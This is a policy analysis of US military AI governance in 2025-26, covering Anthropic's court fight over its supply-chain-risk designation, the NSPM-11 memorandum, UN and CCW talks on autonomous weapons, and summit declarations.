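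Other suppliers accepted the department's wording, including OpenAI, which announced its agreement on 28 February. The part it published allows all lawful purposes, but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later rewrite of Directive 3000.09 would not loosen it. It also said it would keep control of its safety systems and involve its own cleared staff. These terms are closer to Anthropic's than "any lawful use" suggests, but the limit on weapons comes from the government's rules instead of the company's judgment. That limit is weaker than a ban, because the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

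### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
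| Result | The designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic were unlawful | The Pentagon may remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' defense work |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco paused the measures in March. She wrote that if the concern was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, called her decision a disgrace and claimed it had dozens of factual errors.

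In August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The court noted that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic could not access Claude once the department had installed it. MeriTalk stressed that the ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

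The Washington judges were more deferential from the start. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 8 April they refused to suspend the other designation. They weighed what they called "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. In September the majority upheld the designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes its view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds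 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she did not think the statute covers a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

The two rulings look less contradictory once it is clear that they addressed different models. Lin focused on a model the department already had, which Anthropic had no way to affect, while the Washington majority focused on what Anthropic might build into the next one. Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models makes the majority's concern more important, because the department depends on the supplier's training choices each time it takes a new version.

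The majority's reasoning could also affect frontier AI governance. Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. If such training can count as manipulation whatever its purpose, the same statute might apply to many of them. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic made a similar complaint in the petition it filed on 13 October, arguing that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government can answer that it needs to use the power only where a restriction obstructs lawful military work, but companies must then trust it to keep to that limit.

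On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably hear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude unless the full court hears the case.

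### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June (6 June in some accounts), Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which made much of the department's position official policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It directs them to get the most advanced models from several suppliers without delay.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test and verify it. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to what people worried about loss of control want. Defense and intelligence officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. But they need to publish those methods only "where appropriate", and a planned AI test range depends on money from Congress.

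Trump also prohibited "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban mainly restates existing law and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for following it. It does not address Anthropic's objection to surveillance that remains legal because Congress never anticipated what AI can do with the data.

The memorandum's strictest rules concern suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade, or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a tool during an operation, but a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw would also need the government's approval before changing or switching off the model. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

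Trump also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". That appears to include the framework that prohibited nine uses of AI, including removing the human from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due within 90 days. The annex could restore some of the prohibitions without the public knowing.

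Commentators disagreed about the direction of the change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismissed the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) instead interpreted the memorandum and an executive order of 2 June as signs of a more cautious, custodial stance. Klare is right that Trump wanted more control over AI companies than in 2025. For military uses, though, most of that control goes to the agencies that operate the systems, and giving them control over companies does not itself limit what the agencies can do.

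### Which safeguard can outsiders still influence?

Contract terms looked like the easiest safeguard to influence in 2025. A handful of developers make the leading models, and their employees, customers and investors can put pressure on them without waiting for Congress. Anthropic had kept its two limits while winning more government work. By late 2026, pressure on developers was a much weaker way to secure safeguards. The standard contract language rules out such limits, agencies have instructions to drop suppliers that resist, and an appeals court has accepted a supplier's restrictions as grounds for excluding it. One company's refusal now mainly changes which company supplies the model, so several leading developers would have to refuse together to change what the Pentagon can do.

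Contracts are also hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it could have learned of a breach only from the department, a leak or the press.

Testing rules attract less opposition because commanders want systems that work. The administration has asked for new test methods and more research on control, and the Pentagon has too few experts, so outside researchers could help. GAO can also give Congress information that the department would not publish. But the Barrier Removal Board can waive any test that Congress has not required. Tests also check whether a system does what its operators want, so they could make a surveillance system more accurate without limiting whom it watches.

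Laws take longer to change, but the department's choices have made them more useful as safeguards. If every contract allows "any lawful use", a new statute changes what every supplier's model may do without any renegotiation. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute. Congress had also set conditions on supply chain designations, which gave Anthropic grounds to challenge its designation in addition to its constitutional claims. A wider range of people can try to influence Congress than a procurement office or a company's board. By July, Congress was considering defense bill language against blacklisting domestic companies for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

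Legislation is therefore the best target for most outside groups, while people with technical expertise may achieve more, sooner, by improving tests. Until Congress acts, the administration's approach leaves a large gap in safeguards. No US statute prohibits autonomous weapons, so a contract that permits any lawful use can cover them.

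## Did the changed US position at the UN make a treaty on autonomous weapons less likely?

If the United States joined, a treaty could set limits on autonomous weapons that US law and Pentagon contracts now lack. After the 2025 policy change, the United States began voting against UN resolutions on these weapons, although it had supported earlier ones. This probably made a treaty only slightly less likely, because the United States had already refused to negotiate one under Biden, and the main talks cannot produce a treaty without Russia, which also refuses.

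### The votes in New York

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| General Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| General Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The First Committee is the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and it votes on resolutions before the full Assembly does. Vote totals for the same text can differ noticeably between the two. In 2023 the committee voted 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for limits on powerful AI.

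Few other countries followed the United States, and support fell by only three votes between 2024 and 2026. The *Straits Times* article "Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'" lists the other four opponents in 2026 as Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained. The change in the US vote had little direct effect because no state has a veto in the General Assembly and its resolutions on weapons are not binding.

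The US position may also have changed partly because the resolutions called for different things. The 2024 text set up new talks without a mandate to negotiate, while the 2026 text called for negotiations. A government that had opposed a treaty all along could support the first and reject the second. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Trump administration also opposed UN resolutions on military AI in general and on AI in nuclear command.

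The United States has changed its stated reasons much less than its votes. In March 2023 the US State Department (2023) said it was "not the right time" to start negotiating a binding instrument. In a submission to the UN following the 2023 resolution, the United States argued that international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, already contains the prohibitions and regulations needed for autonomous weapons. It wanted states to spell out how those rules apply, and had proposed draft articles with several other countries to do so.

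Trump's delegation took a similar position in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting in Geneva. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, records the US delegate asking for more work on how humanitarian law applies and what states should do to comply with it. The delegate also wanted governments to voluntarily share how they comply in practice.

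### What the experts agreed in September

The Geneva talks take place under the CCW, and every decision needs consensus. The convention dates from 1980 and is a framework to which the parties add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties hold a review conference every five years. In between, a Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work on autonomous weapons.

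In 2023 the parties asked this group to agree on elements of an instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described five main elements:

- a shared description of what a lethal autonomous weapon is
- confirmation that humanitarian law applies to such weapons
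- a requirement for control and human judgment, to ensure that their use complies with the law
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life
- measures on responsibility and accountability

The US delegation called the report a collective success and singled out the agreed description and the paragraphs on human judgment. Supporters of a treaty were less happy. Brazil's delegate complained that the final text had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability. It also failed to recognize a prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit, though Brazil considers that prohibition part of existing law. Austria's delegate blamed a few delegations for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute.

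RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* cites earlier reports that US and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. If the reports are right, this is the clearest case in 2026 of US diplomats weakening the content of a possible treaty. But the 2025 policy change may not explain it, because Directive 3000.09 did not require a person to approve every target under Biden either, so his delegation might also have objected.

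### One week in November

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went into the Review Conference with a proposal to negotiate a new protocol within a year. The United States instead proposed non-binding guidelines that would take five years to write, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which cites the American broadcaster NPR.

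In September the US delegation had given a reason for taking longer when it argued that an instrument would require more detailed legal and technical work than before, with specialist subgroups and more meetings each year. For example, legal reviews of weapons modified after approval were still unresolved. But Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, rejected the five-year plan and said states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

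Russia held up the conference before delegates could properly discuss either proposal. On 16 November it blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. No other state backed Russia's demand that observers speak only at the end, according to the German news agency DPA.

Russia had raised this objection before. At the opening session in September, its delegate complained that observers had used CCW meetings since 2022 to make political accusations against member states (United Nations, 2026). Campaigners suspected that Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine. The parties had already skipped the general debate at their 2025 annual meeting, which lasted only 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

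The conference ended at about 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, who presided, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group will develop the text and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol (Anews).

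Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding text remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting humanitarian law, regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

Russia, the United States and others also opposed a mandate for treaty talks at the previous review conference, in December 2021, when Biden was president. The parties merely let the expert group continue with no concrete goal (Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021)). The 2026 mandate goes further, since it has a deadline and is meant to produce an instrument. That progress is probably due mostly to three years of work by the experts, but the result makes it hard to blame the 2025 shift in US policy for the lack of a negotiating mandate.

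### Who stood where?

Sources disagree about the US role in the November talks. Activists told the Associated Press that both Russia and the United States had blocked stronger language. Diplomats told The Guardian, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept.

The two accounts are compatible. The United States helped limit what the conference could agree on by opposing a binding mandate and offering a much slower alternative, but Russia nearly prevented any agreement. The United States did not join Russia's attempt to keep observers out, and it accepted the final compromise. In September it had also avoided ruling out any particular wording for the mandate.

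Reports conflict more sharply about France and Germany. NPR counted them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, citing The Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as countries that wanted only a political commitment. The statements France and Germany made at the September meeting fit neither description well.

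| State | What its delegate asked for in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Brazil, New Zealand | A mandate to negotiate, preferably for a binding text |
| France | Open to a mandate to negotiate, but ready to accept whatever could win consensus |
| Germany | A new mandate for work on "a meaningful instrument", with no legal form specified |
| China | A "mutually acceptable mandate" and continued development of rules |
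| India | Enough time for further deliberation, without stigmatizing the technology |
| United States | Probably several years of work, with more sessions each year |
| Russia | More discussion in the expert group, and no new restrictions |

In November France tried to build support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Germany's position seems to have softened. In 2021 its new government pledged to seek a binding international ban, but in September 2026 its delegate did not ask for one. France and Germany are therefore best seen as countries that would accept a treaty but would not insist on one.

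The two governments in the middle may be easier to persuade than the US government. Their support would not stop other countries from vetoing a treaty in the CCW, but it would make a treaty outside the CCW much more useful because both have large arms industries.

### What a US change of mind would add

Under consensus, every opponent has to give way. If the opponents decide independently, the chance of a binding mandate is therefore the product of each one's chance of agreeing:

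P(binding mandate) = P(Russia agrees) × P(US agrees) × P(Israel agrees)

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates, and they leave out every other country that might object.

| Scenario | Russia | US | Israel | Chance of a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reluctant, as before 2025 | 2% | 10% | 50% | 0.1% |
| US more hostile | 2% | 5% | 50% | 0.05% |
| US changes its mind | 2% | 90% | 50% | 0.9% |
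| Only Russia changes its mind | 90% | 5% | 50% | 2.25% |
| Both change their minds | 90% | 90% | 50% | 40.5% |

In this example, greater US hostility halves the chance of a mandate, but the chance was already so low that it falls by only 0.05 percentage points. US support multiplies the chance by 18 but still leaves it below 1%. The product can never be higher than the lowest number in the row, so while Russia has a 2% chance of agreeing, no change in the US position can raise the chance of a mandate above 2%.

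The same US change would have a much larger effect if Russia dropped its opposition first, raising the chance of a treaty from 2.25% to 40.5%. The 2025 shift therefore makes a treaty only slightly less likely today, but it could make one much less likely if a future Russian government wanted an agreement.

Governments do not decide independently. Israel might follow the United States, and Russia might find it harder to refuse alone. If a US change of mind made Israel certain to agree and doubled Russia's chance to 4%, the combined chance would be 0.04 × 0.9 × 1, or 3.6%, which is higher but still low. Isolation also does not seem to deter Russia much, since in November it blocked the agenda over a demand that no other state supported.

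US support could, however, make a real difference to how specific any non-binding rules are. The United States wants such rules, Russia has accepted the experts' text as a basis for more discussion, and both say that humans should control these weapons. The reported amendments in September are therefore more worrying than the votes in New York.

### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

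The United States argues against a treaty mainly on the grounds that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In a working paper written during Trump's first term, the United States (2019) argued that three requirements of humanitarian law provide a "comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons. Distinction requires armed forces to attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires armed forces to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

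These rules apply to any weapon, so an army that uses an autonomous drone to attack civilians breaks the law just as it would with a rifle. On this view, states need good practice, which means testing, legal reviews before a weapon enters service, and training. The paper also argued that autonomy could help armed forces comply with the law, and a more precise weapon may kill fewer bystanders. A treaty written too early might prohibit such a weapon, or set definitions that new technology soon makes useless.

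Russia gives much the same reasons. Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* that Russia also fears a ban on "killer robots" would cover highly automated systems that armies already use. It therefore wants agreement on what the rules would cover before anyone sets a date for signing them.

The ICRC agrees that existing law applies, but doubts that users of autonomous weapons can always follow it. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) explains that someone who activates such a weapon probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. But proportionality requires a judgment about a particular attack. A commander who sends a drone to search a town for armored vehicles cannot weigh the harm to people near a vehicle that the drone has not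 yet found.

The United States answers that the commander can make this judgment before launch by limiting where and when the weapon may attack. That works well for a ship's missile defenses, which may operate miles from any civilians, but less well for a drone that searches a populated area for hours while people move around.

The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to target people, and to restrict the rest. The two sides should be fairly close on unpredictable weapons. If existing law already rules out weapons whose effects users cannot limit, a binding text that prohibits them would place few new limits on an army that follows the law. It would also give every country the same interpretation. Austria's delegate warned in September that national interpretations could multiply without one, and Russia's delegate said that each state should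 choose its own forms of human control.

The United States and the ICRC do disagree about weapons that target people. Humanitarian law allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers, so a machine that reliably attacked only enemy combatants, and recognized those who had surrendered or been wounded, might comply with it. The ICRC would still prohibit such a machine because it believes machines should not make life-and-death decisions. Existing law cannot settle this disagreement, because the ICRC is asking for a new rule. The United States can reply that the ban would also rule out weapons that might spare civilians, but the evidence for such weapons would have to come from tests that armed forces rarely publish.

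### A treaty without the main military powers

Supporters of a treaty can pursue one without consensus. Governments banned antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through separate negotiations, although the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by majority vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013.

A third option is for a state to propose a new protocol under Article 8 of the CCW, which leads to a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65. The coalition counted 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and 130 countries that supported a binding instrument.

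The margin is only one, and some states that are ready to negotiate might not agree to a conference that the military powers oppose. South Africa, for instance, wanted a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks outside the convention. Article 8 also requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus. Opponents who attended the conference could therefore claim a veto over the final protocol, even though they could not veto the decision to hold the conference.

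The main objection to all these routes is that the countries building autonomous weapons would not join. Singapore's delegate said a treaty without the states that have significant capabilities could hardly be effective. Kozyulin compared a rushed treaty to the Arms Trade Treaty, which he described as a success on paper that changed little in practice.

The landmine treaty is the best evidence that a treaty can matter without US support. A group of willing states went first and put pressure on the rest, which largely worked. The United States never joined, but Barack Obama in 2014 limited most US use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean peninsula. Trump removed those limits, and Biden restored them in 2022. Pressure from a treaty can therefore influence a country outside it, but it doesn't bind the next president. Members can also leave, as European countries have recently done because of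 threats from Russia (Al-Monitor, 2026).

Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatize than mines. Investigators can dig up and photograph a mine, but the difference between a legal and a prohibited drone attack may be a software setting that determines whether a person had to approve the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often does not show how much humans were involved in an attack. Armed forces also expect more from autonomy than they did from mines, so they would give up more by accepting a ban.

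A treaty among willing states could still be useful even if the United States and Russia stayed out. It would bind its members' armed forces and, if it prohibited transfers and assistance, their manufacturers. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons could reach armed groups and criminals, and export rules in a hundred countries would make that harder. US allies that joined would have to work out which American systems they could operate alongside. If the treaty covered European producers, American companies might also design some weapons to meet its rules so they could sell them in Europe.

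The 2025 shift has mixed effects on the prospects for a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. The United States cannot veto such a treaty, and now that it is more hostile, supporters have less reason to weaken the text to win its signature. But the CCW experts' new mandate gives cautious governments a reason to wait. Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all wanted the work to stay within the CCW, and as long as the United States keeps attending, they can argue against leaving before the experts finish in 2028.

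## Which other international texts did the United States refuse, and what did refusal change?

Outside the CCW, the United States refused five international texts on AI between February 2025 and February 2026. Other governments adopted all five, and few joined the United States in refusing them. The United States did endorse a declaration in New Delhi during the same period.

| Text | Date | Content | Support | US position |
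|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris AI Action Summit statement | February 2025 | Broad principles for open, inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 signatories | Did not sign |
| UN resolution on military AI | Late 2025 | Three days of informal talks in Geneva | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Against |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Late 2025 | Human control over nuclear command systems | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Against |
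| A Coruña summit document on military AI | 5 February 2026 | Voluntary practices for testing, training and accountability | 45 states by July 2026 | Did not endorse |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 12 February 2026 | 40 experts to assess AI's effects and risks | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstaining | Against |
| New Delhi summit declaration | 21 February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on access to AI and its use | About 90 countries and organizations | Endorsed |

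### Which refusals reversed an earlier position?

The United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The new resolution mainly arranged a three-day exchange of views and asked UN officials to summarize it. Only Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi joined the United States in voting against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

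The United States' *Explanation of vote* argued that the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over AI and American forces, and that letting the UN determine AI's future would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The administration objected mostly to what the resolution might lead to, as it had with Biden's reporting duty for frontier developers. That concern has some basis, since the CCW's work on autonomous weapons also began with informal meetings. But the resolution was not binding, and the United States could have attended the Geneva talks and still opposed any later step.

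The United States also did not object to every part of the resolution. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records separate votes on 14 paragraphs, and no country voted against three of them.

The United States also reversed its position at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. It endorsed the documents from the first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, while China endorsed only the first, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Neither country endorsed the document from the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain.

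The voluntary A Coruña document (REAIM, 2026) recommends that armed forces test AI systems for defined uses, keep audit trails and make clear which people are responsible for decisions. It also recommends that software advising commanders support their judgment, not replace it. The document includes loss of control among the risks of military AI and warns that advances up to and including superintelligence may outpace methods for checking that systems are safe. It therefore covers concerns from both the military and frontier AI agendas.

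Waldersee's Reuters report on the summit, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), gives no reason for the US decision. The decision fits poorly with what US diplomats had told the UN months earlier, when they welcomed talks on military AI outside the organization, as REAIM is. However, the declaration takes note of the UN resolution that the United States had just opposed, which may partly explain the refusal.

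A week later the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI. UN members had planned the panel in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted by consensus in 2024, when Biden was president. AP (2026) quotes the US delegate Lauren Lovelace calling the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also objected that its members were not selected transparently, and warned against giving authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

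Ukraine shared part of that last concern and abstained because the panel includes a Russian expert. But the panel assesses evidence and cannot regulate anyone. Two of its 40 members are American and two are Chinese.

The United States refused to sign in Paris three weeks after Trump took office, though it had signed declarations at the two earlier summits in that series, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, later said that Vance had gone to Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Britain did not sign either, but for nearly the opposite reason. It wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security.

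The US vote against the resolution on nuclear command mostly continued existing policy. The resolution was new in 2025, so the United States had no earlier vote to reverse. Britain and France also voted against it, and the three countries explained their votes jointly, as they did on several other nuclear resolutions that year. RSIS found that every nuclear-armed state either voted against it or abstained.

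These governments may still oppose letting machines launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of such decisions. India, which abstained in 2025, told the UN in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). But the resolution's demand for human control extends well beyond the launch decision, to whole command and communications systems. The resolution also describes this control as an interim measure until states eliminate nuclear weapons, a goal on which the nuclear powers often vote against the majority.

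Even so, the US vote mattered more after Trump apparently rescinded Biden's rule on human involvement in nuclear decisions, in June 2026, because the United States had then neither supported the UN text nor kept a public presidential rule.

### Why sign in New Delhi?

The administration still accepted at least one international text, the New Delhi declaration. Fortune (2026) reported that the United States and China endorsed it, and The Week (2026) also lists Russia, Britain and France as endorsers. Yet in his speech at the summit, Kratsios told other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

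Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the signature as a sign that the United States may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the United States had turned down another voluntary text in A Coruña 16 days earlier.

A text's subject probably influenced whether the United States signed it as much as its legal form did. The New Delhi declaration is mainly about spreading AI and its benefits. This suited the United States, which was already seeking to export its AI. Kratsios used the summit to promote those exports, with new financing for countries that buy American chips and models. The A Coruña document would have committed the United States politically to practices for its own armed forces. The US signature in New Delhi is therefore weak evidence that the administration would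 accept limits on military AI or frontier developers.

### What happened to the Political Declaration?

The State Department's 2023 Political Declaration on military AI should have suited the Trump administration because it is voluntary, follows Pentagon policy and is separate from the UN.

The declaration now looks dormant. The Trump administration seems neither to have withdrawn from it nor to have held a public meeting of the endorsing states. When US diplomats explained their 2025 vote on military AI, they cited the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles as proof of American leadership, but did not mention the declaration. Defense officials from the endorsing states may still be cooperating privately.

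Letting the declaration lapse would matter most to people worried about loss of control, because it says states should keep the ability to deactivate their systems. The A Coruña document has similar passages on testing, training and legal reviews, but none on deactivating systems. The administration could revive the declaration without a new negotiation or a vote in Congress.

### Did other countries follow the United States?

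At the UN, only Paraguay voted with the United States against the scientific panel, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted for it.

These allies had voted for the scientific panel and the military AI resolution, but they were willing to reject a UN text on AI when they disliked its content. In November 2026, a committee approved a Russian draft on the civilian uses of AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Western countries particularly resisted its passages on sharing technology, according to the Russian news site CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

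A Coruña is the only case where the US refusal may have greatly reduced support for a text. More than 60 states had endorsed the Seoul document. Of the 85 states that attended in A Coruña, 35 signed on the day. The list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 by July, still at least a quarter fewer than in Seoul.

It is hard to say how much of this fall the United States caused. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. That hesitation was an effect of US foreign policy in general, and the same countries might have hesitated even if the United States had signed. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. RSIS thought the summit had also lost momentum because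 it took place months late. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are among the countries that work most closely with the US military, all signed even though the United States did not.

Supporters also plan to hold a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, although RSIS had doubted whether there would be one.

The US absence probably limits what these texts can achieve more than it reduces the number of signatures. For example, states that endorsed the A Coruña document agreed to consider crisis communications and to share information on how they review weapons. These measures are meant to stop armed forces from misreading each other. They would be most valuable between the United States and China, but neither has endorsed the document.

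### Had voluntary texts ever changed what governments do?

There is little evidence that voluntary texts on military AI changed how armed forces behave, even when the United States supported them. The Political Declaration largely restated what the Pentagon already did. China endorsed the Hague document and then declined the next one, apparently without consequences. The A Coruña document left out the boldest recommendation from REAIM's expert commission, a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If these texts had little effect before 2025, losing US support for them made little difference in the short term.

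Voluntary agreements on frontier AI have a somewhat better record, because some of them created organizations or regular reporting. Britain and the United States set up safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and CAISI still convenes an international network of such institutes, according to Brookings. The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development later began collecting companies' reports on how they follow it. Outsiders can check those reports, but the reports do not prove that any company became more careful.

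By this standard, the scientific panel may be the most important of the five texts. Its members serve three-year terms and can publish regardless of what the United States thinks of them. A purely political statement like the one from Paris has no staff or schedule, so it depends much more on continued government interest.

### Direct talks between Trump and Xi

While the United States opposed UN texts, it began discussing AI risks directly with China. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries would meet by November.

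Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He presented this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The talks are good evidence that the administration objects more to international institutions than to limits on AI in general. They also involve the two countries that matter most, neither of which endorsed the A Coruña document. Only those two governments would have to consent to an agreement between them, whereas Russia can block one in the CCW.

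But it is not clear what they agreed to, because Bessent described the understanding in two ways in the same interview. In one version, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. That could be stricter than current US policy, which permits some autonomous weapons. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." That would hardly restrict autonomous weapons, because a general could comply by ordering an offensive and then letting thousands of drones choose their own targets.

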